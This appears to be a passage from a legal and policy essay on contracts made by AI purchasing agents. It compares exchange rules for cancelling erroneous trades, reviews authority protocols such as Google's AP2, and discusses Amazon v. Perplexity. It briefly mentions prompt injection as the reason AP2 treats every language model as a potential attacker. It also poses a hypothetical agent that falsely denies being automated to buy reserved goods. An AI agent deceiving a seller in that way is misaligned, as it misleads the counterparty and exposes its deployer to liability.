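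The rule would also need a cut-off to protect people who buy the goods in the meantime. A cut-off of a few days would do little harm for boxes in a warehouse, but cryptocurrency and shares can change hands many times in that period, which is one reason exchanges write their own rules for cancelling mistaken trades.

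## Whether stock-exchange rules for cancelling bad trades can be copied

Stock markets have let programs trade with programs for decades, and their rules for pricing errors do not depend on what either party knew. American exchanges cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, those priced so far from the going price that the rules treat them as mistakes. Quoine could not rely on such a rule because its notice about aberrant prices never became part of its customers' agreement. Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law lets parties agree otherwise, so a marketplace for AI agents could adopt an exchange-style rule even in a country that enacts the article. Whether the rule would also work for goods such as cardboard boxes depends on why it works for shares.

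### How an exchange identifies an error

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, handles trades in listed shares that take place off the exchanges. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, an officer starts from a reference price, normally the last sale of the same share reported anywhere in the national market. The officer works out how far the disputed trade was from that price, as a percentage, and compares the result with a band:

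| Reference price | Band in market hours, for the few shares without price limits | Band outside market hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

If a share last sold for $40 and somebody sells it at 6 p.m. for $35, the 12.5% difference makes the trade clearly erroneous. At $36.50, the difference is 8.75% and the trade normally stands. A separate scale applies when errors affect many stocks within five minutes. The threshold is then 10% for an event involving five to 19 stocks and 30% for 20 or more.

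The test leaves some room for judgment. Outside market hours, an officer may also consider company news, a system malfunction or a recent trading halt, and may choose another reference price if the last sale has become a poor guide. None of the factors the rule lists concerns what the buyer or seller knew.

FINRA's officer acts without waiting for a complaint and generally decides within 30 minutes of learning about the trade, whereas on an exchange the losing side usually has to complain. The amended text of Nasdaq's Rule 11890 (Nasdaq, 2022) uses the same bands but requires a written complaint within 30 minutes of the trade. Nasdaq can accept a complaint up to 60 minutes after the trade if the price was extreme, for example if it was off by more than three times the band. Nasdaq notifies the other side, and an official generally decides within 30 minutes of receiving the complaint. A broker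 pays $250 for each unsuccessful complaint after the first two in a month, which discourages traders from contesting every deal they regret.

A broker who disagrees with FINRA's officer has 30 minutes from the notice to appeal. According to FINRA's *11894. Review by the Uniform Practice Code (“UPC”) Committee*, a panel of at least three members hears the appeal, and no more than half may come from firms with a substantial market-making business. The cancellation takes effect while the appeal is pending. The panel usually rules the same day, and the parties can still go to arbitration. But nobody can appeal a ruling that FINRA makes jointly with the exchanges.

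### Price limits and price adjustments

In 2020, FINRA still applied the 10%, 5% and 3% bands to market-hours trades in general. Since October 2022, most of those trades have not been reviewable, because exchanges now rely on price limits to prevent bad trades. Under this "limit up-limit down" system, each share may trade only within a range around its recent price. If the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading. MIAX Pearl (2022), one of the exchanges that narrowed its reviews, explained that the limits already gave similar protection. Review is still possible when the limits fail, for instance because nobody published them or a technical fault let a trade through.

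In a letter to the regulator, the exchanges that run the limit up-limit down (LULD) Plan said they believe it has reduced the harm from sudden price moves and erroneous trades. They are judging their own system, but preventing a bad trade has a clear advantage over cancelling it later, when the buyer may have already resold the shares.

An exchange can also reject an order before it reaches anyone. The 24X exchange rejects orders priced too far from the best current quote. In November 2025, it tightened its limits outside market hours from 20%, 10% and 6% to the daytime figures of 10%, 5% and 3%, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchange Shields Traders from Wild Price Blunders in All Sessions* (2025).

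Futures exchanges often correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it. A futures contract fixes a price for later delivery, and many traders buy one to offset a risk elsewhere, so cancelling it would leave them exposed to that risk. CME Group, the largest American operator of futures exchanges, can move the price to the edge of a range around the fair market price. If the fair price is $80 and the range extends $2 either side, a mistaken sale at $70 becomes a sale at $78. The buyer keeps the contract at $2 below the fair price, and the seller's loss falls from $10 to $2.

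Stock markets have also adjusted bad trades instead of cancelling them. According to a 1998 notice in FINRA's archive, Nasdaq's officers gained the power to change the price or size of an erroneous trade, which previously only an appeals committee could do. The complaint form in MIAX's *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023) has a line where members can enter a price they would prefer to a cancellation.

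### Trading while most people sleep

Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are set to begin trading shares 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Nasdaq and NYSE Arca Are Set to Launch 23-Hour Stock Trading*). Overnight trading is more like the weekend when the agents made 12,000 purchases than daytime trading is, because programs may make many trades before anyone at their owners' offices checks them.

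The Securities and Exchange Commission approved temporary price limits for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Each share has two reference prices, its official closing price and the price of its last sale of at least a standard lot as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $100 and its last such sale is at $104, it can trade overnight between $80 and $124.80. The exchanges chose two prices because companies often publish news after the close, which can make the closing price out of date. Hitting a limit does not pause trading automatically, but the main exchange can halt trading in the share for the rest of the night. The exchanges will study the results before proposing permanent limits.

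NYSE Arca will also review overnight trades for cancellation on the same basis as those in its early and late sessions, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026). The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) describes the same approach for Nasdaq's night session. The price limit allows larger moves than the cancellation band does. If the $100 share last sold at $100 and someone then sells it for $85, the price limit does not block the trade, but the 15% drop is well beyond the 6% band for cancellation. On Nasdaq the seller would have to complain within 30 minutes, perhaps at two in the morning.

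As further precautions, NYSE Arca will reject overnight orders to trade at whatever the going price is, and will let a broker block all its own orders from executing overnight. A company could use a similar block to keep its AI agents from trading when no staff are on duty to notice an error.

Off-exchange trades needed a different reform because, under the old rule, brokers could wait until 4:15 a.m. to report a 9 p.m. trade, so the "last sale" might be hours old. FINRA (2026) planned to require overnight reports within 10 seconds, starting on the same day as the longer hours.

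### What the cut-offs cost in 2010, 2012 and 2023

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the prices of many American shares and funds collapsed within minutes and then recovered. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges and FINRA decided afterwards to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at prices more than 60% away from the last price before 2:40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

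Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back because $15 was 62.5% below the earlier price, but someone who sold at $17, or 57.5% below, lost $23 a share. The cut-off could also hurt buyers. If a trader had bought at $15 and resold at $30 minutes later, the exchange would have cancelled the purchase but not the sale, and the trader would have had to buy a share at about $40 to deliver it.

Nobody knew the 60% figure in advance. In the official report on the crash, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission recorded traders' complaints that the process was not transparent. They warned that uncertainty about which trades will be cancelled can make traders less willing to buy when prices fall. In June 2010 the New York Stock Exchange proposed replacing its rule on joint market rulings with one for events involving 20 or more securities. The published band for such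 events is now 30%.

A published threshold also has a drawback, because mistaken trades that fall short of it are not cancelled. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large trading firm, installed new software on its servers but missed one of them. Over about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, its system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, where the price had moved at least 30% from the opening. Most of the other trades looked ordinary, because each was close in price to the one before it.

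The outcome was fair to those who had traded with Knight in good faith, and it gave other firms a strong reason to test their software. But it also shows that a percentage band is far better at catching a few large errors than many small ones. If AI agents overpaid by 9% on each of 12,000 orders averaging $500, their deployer would lose $540,000, and no order would reach a 10% band.

On 24 January 2023, an error by the New York Stock Exchange caused a group of shares to begin trading without the opening auction, which normally produces the day's first price. Bloomberg's *NYSE Says Certain Orders Will Be Canceled After System Issue* (2023) reported that the exchange identified more than 250 affected symbols. The exchange would cancel trades made after the opening bell but before price limits were in place, if their prices fell outside a range it listed for each share. An investor who sold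 just inside the range had no remedy under this rule, even though the exchange had caused the error.

Cut-offs always produce such cases. Exchanges accept them because thousands of investors need to know within the hour whether they own their shares, and a hearing on what each investor expected would take months.

### What the rules depend on

The band is only the visible part of the system. It works because several other things are already in place:

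- Brokers accept the rulebook before they trade, so no one can object later that they never agreed to cancellation.
- An official with access to the trading records decides, and venues coordinate. FINRA generally follows an exchange that has cancelled similar trades, and it leaves trades alone if another exchange has let similar ones stand.
- One ordinary share in a company is the same as any other, so the last sale is a fair guide to the next.
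- Everyone can see the last price, usually within seconds.
- The loser complains within minutes, and an official can undo the trade before money and shares finally change hands.

The first of these would be easy to copy. A marketplace can put the cancellation rule in the terms that every deployer accepts on joining, which would also meet Toomey's objection. The conditions about the goods, the price and the time are harder to copy.

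### The $0.04 boxes under a 10% band

Suppose the two companies had traded on a marketplace that cancels any sale 10% or more away from the reference price. If the reference price for the box is $0.40, a sale at $0.04 is 90% away, so the marketplace cancels it, and nobody has to decide whether the purchasing manager, the programmer or the model knew anything. Even the 60% cut-off of 2010 would have cancelled it.

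The packaging firm could still lose if the marketplace copied Nasdaq's procedure exactly. The firm discovers the error when somebody reconciles the day's sales, hours after Nasdaq's 30-minute deadline, and the extra half hour for extreme prices would not help. FINRA's procedure suits the firm better because an official can act without a complaint. The marketplace's software could compare every sale with the reference price and start a review itself. Better still, it could block a $0.04 quote, as a price limit would, and ask a person at the firm to confirm it.

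The firm's loss would then depend on the choice of reference price. Copying the stock-market rule would mean using the last sale, but language models can repeat an error. If the seller's agent misread the price file for three buyers in a row, the second and third sales would match the first and look normal. Exchanges can avoid this problem by choosing an earlier price. FINRA also treats trades over several days as one event if they all rest on the same fundamentally wrong information about an issue of shares, and it cancels them all, whatever their percentage difference from the reference price. A marketplace could do the same for sales that rest on one misread file. FINRA's power to cancel ends when a trade settles, so a marketplace would need an equivalent cutoff, such as dispatch.

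Using the seller's own price list would be worse. A firm could list its boxes at $0.50 but normally sell them for $0.40, so each normal sale would be 20% below the reference price and the firm could cancel any it regretted. The median price of recent sales of the same box by several sellers would be much harder to manipulate, but it requires several sellers and frequent sales.

The width of the band is a separate problem, because sellers of goods discount on purpose far more often than shares jump by 10% between one sale and the next. A clearance price of $0.30 is 25% below $0.40, so a 10% band would cancel a sale the seller intended. Widening the band to 50% would protect that sale, but a misquote at $0.21 would also stand and cost the firm $1,900 on this order. The marketplace could use a fairly narrow band and exempt discounts that a person at the seller had registered beforehand.

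An adjusted price might suit this buyer better than a cancellation because it is about to run out of boxes. Moving the price to the edge of the band would give it the 10,000 boxes for $3,600, or $0.36 each, which is less than the $0.50 its agent had authority to pay. If the limit had been $0.30, the adjustment would force the company to buy at a price it had ruled out. A marketplace would therefore have to let the buyer choose between the adjusted price and no sale. A futures trader usually doesn't need that choice because it can sell the contract to somebody else at once.

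### A bundle with no market price

Now suppose the agents negotiate for longer. The seller agrees to print the mail-order company's logo on the boxes, store them, deliver them in three instalments and wait 60 days for payment, for a total of $4,600. Nobody has sold this combination before, so there is no last sale to compare the price with.

The marketplace could calculate a reference price by adding up the parts. Plain boxes at $0.40 come to $4,000, but one expert might value the extras at $300 and another at $1,500, which makes the reference price either $4,300 or $5,500. The deal would stand under the first figure, because it is about 7% too expensive, but the marketplace would cancel it under the second, because it is about 16% too cheap. The outcome therefore depends on the valuation rather than the band. A judge applying the law of mistake would have to hear the same experts, but could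 also consider what the two companies had said to each other.

This difficulty arises even when second-hand goods are sold individually. In Anthropic's market, the broken bicycle sold for 42% less when the weaker model represented its seller, but neither price was a mistake.

The price band also fails when the price is right but another term is wrong. Nasdaq's definition of a clearly erroneous trade includes an obvious error in "any term", such as the number of shares, but its numerical test measures only price. In variant (b) the boxes cost the correct $0.40, so a 10% band would leave the indemnity in place. In variant (c) the band could not distinguish calendar days from business days. It might also miss the consumer's assistant's order of 2,000 boxes instead of 20, since the assistant might have paid the market price for each box.

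Other numerical limits would catch some of these errors. A marketplace could hold any order more than ten times the deployer's usual quantity until a person confirmed it. It could also cap what one agent may commit in an hour, which would have helped Knight more than any band on single trades. Indemnities have no usual quantity to compare against, so a marketplace could only ban them or require a person to approve them.

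### Where a marketplace could use such rules

Stock-exchange cancellation rules would best suit standard goods that many sellers offer through one operator. Packaging in common sizes, copier paper, memory chips and hours of computing power on a specified machine come close to this. The operator would see each price as it was agreed, and could cancel an order for computing power as easily as a share trade until the customer had used it. For physical goods, the cut-off should come before dispatch, because after that somebody has to pay for return shipping. Sellers could hold every order for a short time before packing it, which would matter little except for urgent orders.

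Exchange-style cancellation would be a poor fit for custom work, services, used goods and supply contracts that run for months. It would be unavailable when two agents meet on the open web, as in the box sale, unless both belonged to a scheme that covered such deals. Even then, the operator would need a trustworthy record of those deals, and the public reference price would cover only the sales that members had reported.

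An operator that earned a commission on each completed sale might also be slow to cancel, and one that got most of its business from a few large sellers might favor them. FINRA limits how many market-makers can sit on its appeal panels, and a marketplace could partly address the problem in a similar way, with equal numbers of buyers and sellers on its panels. The $250 fee would need changing because it is more than half the price of the disputed boxes, and a firm with a good case might not risk it. But if complaining were free, an agent might contest thousands of sales whenever prices moved. A fee set as a percentage of the order would discourage both sides more evenly.

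Traders who lose a bargain under the rule have a weak objection that a court would have let them keep it, if they accepted a published threshold in advance and would benefit from it when their own agents misquote. Exchanges have shown that businesses will accept some arbitrary results in return for a quick answer. In the 2010 cancellations, traders did not know in advance which trades would be cancelled, and an operator that kept a general power to cancel "unreasonable" sales would create the same uncertainty.

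### A trial on a working marketplace

An operator could test different price bands before cancelling any sales. For a year, it would take a random sample of completed sales between agents and, soon after each one, separately ask a manager on each side whether the company had meant to accept the price. It should ask before prices have moved, because managers who know that a sale went badly may call it an error. The operator would also record when each company first noticed an error. It could then calculate which sales a band of 10%, 20%, 30% or 60% would have cancelled, and count the errors each band would have missed and the intended sales it would have undone.

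In the second stage, a live experiment, the operator would randomly divide standard products into three groups. One would have a cancellation rule, one a price limit that blocked suspicious quotes until a person confirmed them, and one only the ordinary law of mistake. Sellers would know which rule applied. If sellers under the cancellation rule began to misquote more often than the others, the rule would be making them careless, and the operator would have to charge for each cancellation. The operator should also measure the losses of buyers who had already acted on a cancelled sale, such as by turning down another supplier.

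Exchange rules would be worth copying for a product if one price band caught most of the errors, cancelled few intended sales and resolved disputes before dispatch. If the price limit did equally well, it would be the better choice, because it disturbs no completed sale. The same first-stage test would probably fail on negotiated bundles, since the operator would have no reference price. Finding one would remove the main obstacle to using these rules beyond standard goods. An operator might do so by having several independent models value each bundle, if their figures nearly matched.

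## Showing who an agent acts for and what it may agree to

A marketplace knows its members because each one signed up before trading. On the open web, the packaging firm receives a message from an unfamiliar program that claims to be buying for the mail-order company. That claim may be false, and an agent cannot establish its authority just by asserting it. The proof has to come from the mail-order company, and it has to show that the program acts for the company and what the company allowed it to do. Payment companies, standards bodies and researchers have each proposed ways to attach such proof to an agent's messages.

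### Digital signatures and credentials

A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The mail-order company keeps its private key secret and gives its public key to anyone who asks. To sign an order, its software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if a single character changes, and combines it with the private key. The packaging firm then checks the result with the public key. If somebody changes the order from 10,000 boxes to 1,000 on the way, the check fails.

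A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but not who the holder is, because anyone can create a pair of keys and claim to be the mail-order company. A verifiable credential identifies the holder. It is a signed statement, such as "this public key belongs to the mail-order company", from an issuer the seller already trusts, perhaps a bank. Some credentials let the holder reveal only selected entries, so a buyer could prove that the packaging firm is on its list of approved suppliers without showing the rest of the list.

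Neither technique tests whether the content makes sense. If the packaging firm's software signs a quote at $0.04, the signature is as valid as it would be at $0.40.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Each has an open form, which sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed form, which approves a single purchase.

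If the purchasing manager is at the screen when the agent finds the boxes, the manager can look at the final order and sign the closed mandates directly. In the box sale the manager is away, so the manager signs the open mandates in advance and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so another program that stole them could not use them.

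| Record | Who signs it | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The deployer, or the agent's provider on the deployer's approval | Acceptable goods, quantities and sellers | The seller |
| Open payment mandate | The deployer, or the agent's provider on the deployer's approval | Limits on the amount, payee, means of payment and dates | The buyer's payment service, the card network and the seller's payment processor |
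| Checkout | The seller | The goods, prices and total | The agent, before it approves the order |
| Closed mandates | The agent, if the deployer is absent | Approval of this checkout and this payment | The same companies that check the open mandates |
| Receipts | The seller and its payment processor | Success, or the reason for refusal | The buyer's side |

The provider's signature is weaker evidence of consent than one made with a key that the purchasing manager controls. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the provider may show the deployer the limits and obtain approval in its own app, then sign with its own key. If the manager later denied approving anything, the packaging firm would have to rely on the provider's account of its own software.

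AP2 does not require anyone to trust the agent. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker. The screen on which the manager approves the limits must not run on a language model, and all checks must run in deterministic code, which is why the limits are numbers and lists.

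Before completing the order, the seller must verify the signatures, confirm that the hash in the closed mandate matches the checkout it issued, and test the order against each limit in the open checkout mandate. The seller normally does not see the buyer's price ceiling, because the payment mandate goes to the payment companies. That protects buyers, since agents that reveal their budgets often pay more. But AP2 lets one company play several roles, and a seller that processed its own payments would see the ceiling.

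Afterwards, the seller and the agent can each keep the checkout mandate and its receipt, while the payment companies keep the payment records. The hash of the checkout links the two sets. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which adapts the protocol to a wider shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, requires the checkout mandate to contain the full checkout along with the seller's signature. Neither side could then change the order without the change showing.

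### The box order with a signed limit

AP2 has no field for a price per box. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the amount limit applies to the total and is in cents, so the manager's ceiling of $0.50 per box on 10,000 boxes becomes 500,000 cents, or $5,000. That limit alone would allow the agent to buy 6,000 boxes at $0.80, for $4,800. The open checkout mandate can prevent this by requiring exactly 10,000 of an approved item.

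Even together, the two limits do not quite match the manager's instruction. If the boxes cost $0.48 each and delivery costs $300, the total is $5,100, and the payment service rejects an order that the manager would probably have accepted. The documentation also defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50. If the buyer's software wrote 500000 for $5,000 and a payment service read it as dollars, the maximum would be $500,000.

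The list of approved items causes a more basic difficulty because each entry needs a product identifier, and the manager has not chosen a supplier yet. The agent could search first, propose matching boxes from several firms and ask the manager to approve the list. That would take the manager a few minutes and exclude any cheaper supplier the agent found later. Leaving out the list would keep the agent free to choose among suppliers but remove the check on quantity.

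The mistaken sale passes every test. The goods, the quantity and the seller are right, and $400 is well below $5,000. AP2 allows a minimum amount, and a $2,000 minimum would have blocked the sale. Few buyers would think to set one, though a company that wanted to avoid disputes over obvious misquotes might. Without a minimum, the mandates prove that the packaging firm's system quoted $0.04 and that the mail-order company had allowed a purchase at that price. Whether the company can hold the firm to that price still depends on the law of mistake.

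### Visa, Mastercard and registries

Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, and published it in October 2025. It applies earlier than AP2, when an agent first arrives at a shop's site. The agent signs its web requests, and the shop looks up the matching public key in a directory that Visa runs. The shop can then tell an approved shopping agent from an anonymous bot, and the agent can pass on details that help the shop recognise the customer. The protocol therefore gives better evidence of who the agent is than of what its deployer allowed.

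Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the customer's card number with a token for a particular agent to use. Mastercard later developed Verifiable Intent with Google to record what the customer approved. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, a standards body best known for passkeys, explains that Verifiable Intent complements AP2. AP2 standardises how people define and communicate an agent's limits, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence that they agreed to those limits. Verifiable Intent links the customer to a key, often one held on a phone, and shows each company only the part of the record it needs. Neither function adds anything about legal terms.

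By late 2026, companies had launched these schemes, but the common standard was unfinished. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google and Mastercard contributed their specifications to the FIDO Alliance on 28 April 2026. The alliance put members from Mastercard and Visa in charge of the payments group, which makes competing schemes from the two networks less likely. AP2 is still at version 0.2. Its 60 launch partners have shown interest, but a firm can support a protocol without processing any purchases through it. Visa reported in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent transactions, which is only trial volume for a card network. A court could not yet treat checking mandates as ordinary practice among packaging suppliers.

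Other projects would give an agent an identifier that lasts beyond one purchase. The *Agent Identity Protocol* is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards and accepts drafts from anyone. Under this protocol, a successful earlier interaction is not enough for an agent to be trusted. Agents carry short-lived credentials, and for sensitive operations the other side checks in real time whether a registry has withdrawn them. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, instead registers each agent as a token to which others can attach feedback.

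A lasting identifier would let the packaging firm see whether an agent's earlier orders had ended in disputes. But the deployer may replace the model behind the identifier overnight, and error rates differ widely between models, so a good record may describe a model that is no longer in use. If the identifier is a blockchain token, it can also be transferred to a new owner. For contract law, the useful part of a registry entry is the name of the person currently responsible for the agent.

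### Identifying the software or the person behind it

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general scheme. It would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would present three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records the permissions the user gave the agent. The paper also suggests translating instructions in ordinary language into precise access rules that a person can inspect. Companies already use the underlying login systems, so the mail-order company could adopt this scheme without waiting for the card networks.

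*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. The other side could use it to look up safety certifications, reports of past incidents or a person to contact if the system malfunctions. The paper compares this to aviation, where an identifier can pick out one aircraft and also lead to information about every aircraft of the same type. In the box sale, such a lookup might have warned the mail-order company that the seller's model often misread price files, but it would not have shown either side what the other's agent was allowed to accept.

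*How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of identification that may matter in law. Thin identification connects each action of an AI system to a human who answers for it. Thick identification picks out the AI system itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, which is difficult because software can copy itself, split up and run on several models at once. The paper proposes solving this with a company run by AI agents, much as Delaware's bill would allow.

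Thin identification is enough for the box sale. The packaging firm needs to know which company owes it money, and it makes no legal difference whether one program or twelve placed the order. Thick identification would matter if the agent itself owned property or faced penalties, or if a seller wanted to rely on its track record.

### The European wallet and the UN's law on identity

The European Union's revised identity regulation, eIDAS 2, creates a digital wallet that can hold official proof of a person's attributes. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, suggests that the wallet could also prove an agent's authority by holding an attestation such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which a merchant could check online. Every EU country must recognise such attestations, and nobody may reject one merely because it is electronic. Attestations from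 qualified issuers, and some other kinds, have the same legal effect as paper ones.

Unlike AP2, a European attestation therefore has a legal status that does not depend on a private network's rules. The regulation also defines attributes broadly enough to include those of an object, so X need not be a legal person. Rida argues that ordinary national agency law still limits the authority, and that an AI agent has no will of its own and merely expresses someone else's. Rida's view combines the tool theory with agency law's limits, which DeMott's approach would allow only in part.

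The regulation requires member states to offer a wallet by the end of 2026. At first, the wallet will be most useful to consumers, such as the mover who wanted 20 boxes. A company's wallet would have to establish who may act for the company before anyone could rely on a limit an employee had set.

UNCITRAL's 2022 model law on identity management and trust services deals with a more basic question, the identity of people and companies, and has no rules on what their software may agree to. Where the law requires identification, it lets people use reliable electronic means to meet that requirement. It also provides for the recognition of foreign identity services and makes the companies that provide identity services liable for certain failures. If both countries had adopted it, a seller in Singapore could rely on it to establish that a key belonged to a buyer in another state. The model law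 does not require anyone to identify themselves, leaving that to other law and each seller's terms.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main lawsuit on whether an agent must identify itself concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's Assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the Assistant disguised automated browsing as human activity. According to FBT Gibbons, Amazon said it could not tell the Assistant from a person because the Assistant did not identify itself, for instance through a user-agent string, the short label a browser sends with each request.

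Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 a district court barred the Assistant from customers' accounts, reasoning that Amazon had refused permission and that the customers' consent did not change this. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls calling that decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to AI agents.

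The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Assistant runs inside a browser on the customer's computer. It takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions for navigating the page but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges held that the Act applies to persons and that the Assistant is a tool, so it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers.

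On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the Assistant and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court.

The ruling does not give agents a general right to stay anonymous. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges left open claims for breach of Amazon's terms of service and warned that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates directly with a website's servers. The mail-order company's agent probably runs on its provider's servers and contacts sellers from there, so a court might treat it differently.

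For contract law, the reasoning is more useful than the result. A customer who "accesses" Amazon through a tool looks much like one who buys through a tool, and under the tool theory the order would be the customer's own. But the judges were interpreting one word in a hacking statute and had no reason to consider a purchase that the customer did not want. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the issue as whether the agent's acts can count as its developer's access. In a contract dispute, the issue would usually be whether they count as the user's agreement.

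The law on contract formation also does not require an agent to disclose that it is a program. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act applies whether or not either side knew that it was dealing with one. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with AI, but no person takes part when two agents negotiate. A seller that wants disclosure can require it in its terms and refuse agents that do not identify themselves.

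An agent that lies when asked whether it is automated creates a different problem. Suppose a shop reserves a limited release of trainers for human buyers, and an agent gets a pair by denying that it is automated. The deployer would probably have to answer for the false statement, and the shop could ask a court to undo the sale because it would not have sold otherwise. The packaging firm would struggle to make the same argument about cardboard boxes, because it sells through its own agent and has little reason to care whether a person or a program is ordering, as long as the order is genuine and somebody pays.

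### What a signed limit leaves out

A mandate does help to show that the parties formed a contract. The seller signs a checkout to signal that it will fulfil the order, the agent signs its approval of that exact checkout, and the seller returns a receipt. From these records, a court can tell who proposed what and when the other side accepted. The open mandate also supplies the human statement needed to answer Toomey's objection, at least on the buying side. Both benefits are limited to the deal that the protocol can describe.

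Variant (b) depends instead on whether the agent may accept the seller's terms. FBT Gibbons treats browsing, comparing, negotiating, spending, accepting terms, renewing and substituting as separate kinds of authority. AP2's payment limits cover spending, and its open checkout mandate limits only sellers and goods. If the seller's standard terms include an indemnity, the order passes every check even if no one has considered whether the agent could accept that clause.

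The record of the terms may also be incomplete. One of AP2's sample checkouts links to the shop's terms of service instead of including them. The seller's signature then covers the web address but not the text on the page, which the seller could rewrite the next day without invalidating anything. Variant (c) has a milder form of this weakness, because signing "delivery within five days" fixes the wording but not its meaning.

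AP2 claims that its limits strictly bound the worst financial outcome even if an attacker misleads the agent. The limits do cap the price, but not what the company could owe under the indemnity. A $5,000 payment limit restricts what the company pays for the boxes, while a lawsuit by an injured third party could cost it far more. If the company behind the 12,000 weekend purchases had set a budget and a maximum of 500 payments, its agent would have stopped early, but every order it placed could still have included the indemnity clause.

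When instructions are vague, a mandate can carry a genuine signature even though the model chose most of its limits. In AP2, the agent drafts the mandate from its understanding of the task, and the deployer approves it on a trusted screen. If the manager asked for "decent boxes at a sensible price", the agent might propose a broad list of products and a $10,000 ceiling, and a busy manager might approve both. Similarly, Kolt's user, who wanted to turn $100,000 into $1 million, could sign a valid mandate that allowed almost any purchase up to $100,000.

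A mandate could be more detailed, because AP2 lets companies define new kinds of limit, but deterministic code must be able to check each one. Such code cannot reliably decide whether an arbitrary contract shifts legal risk to the buyer, but it can check whether a document's hash, or digital fingerprint, matches one on a list. The mail-order company's legal department could therefore approve two standard sets of terms and list their hashes in the mandate. The seller's system would then have to attach one of those sets of terms to pass the check. The Legal Context Protocol could supply the documents.

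Otherwise the seller can bring the manager back to approve the order. AP2 lets a seller answer an order with an error for an unresolved limit, and the deployer must then approve the final order personally. Doing this for every order would defeat the purpose of having an agent. But if the seller did it only for indemnities and other unusual clauses, and the approval screen showed the clause itself, the seller would have much better evidence of assent than any advance limit could provide.

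### A seller that does not check

Suppose the buyer's agent misreads its task and orders 100,000 boxes at $0.40 each. The open mandate that came with the order allowed only 10,000. The packaging firm supports AP2 but has switched off the check on open mandates to speed up sales. It also lets new business customers pay by invoice, so no payment service checks the $40,000 total against the ceiling. The firm ships all 100,000 boxes and argues that the agent had apparent authority.

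The firm should lose on the extra 90,000 boxes. It had the limit in its own system, in a form that software can check in a fraction of a second, and the mail-order company had done everything it could to make the limit known. The firm could believe the agent had authority only by declining to check, so its belief was not reasonable. This result needs no new statute, because existing doctrine already requires a seller to ask when it knows facts that should raise doubts. It would also give companies a reason to write careful mandates, because sellers would bear the risk of ignoring them.

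The answer changes if the agent sent no mandate. English law once treated anyone who dealt with a company as knowing the limits in its registered constitution, even if they had not read it. Merchants could not stop to study a constitution before each sale, so the courts created exceptions, and Parliament eventually protected outsiders who deal in good faith. Requiring every seller to find out whether some protocol limited the buyer's agent would repeat the mistake, at least while the protocols remain new and incompatible. Delaware's draft bill would bring back something like the old rule for the stated purposes of AI-managed companies.

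A seller that offers to check mandates but accepts an order without one is a harder case. A missing mandate might be a warning sign if nearly all genuine agents sent one, but in late 2026 they do not, so the seller can infer little from its absence. Courts could let this answer change with trade practice, and a marketplace could settle it at once by requiring mandates from all its members. On the deployer's side, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* advises providers to consider how third parties will perceive their agents and to use protocols that show the limits of an agent's authority.

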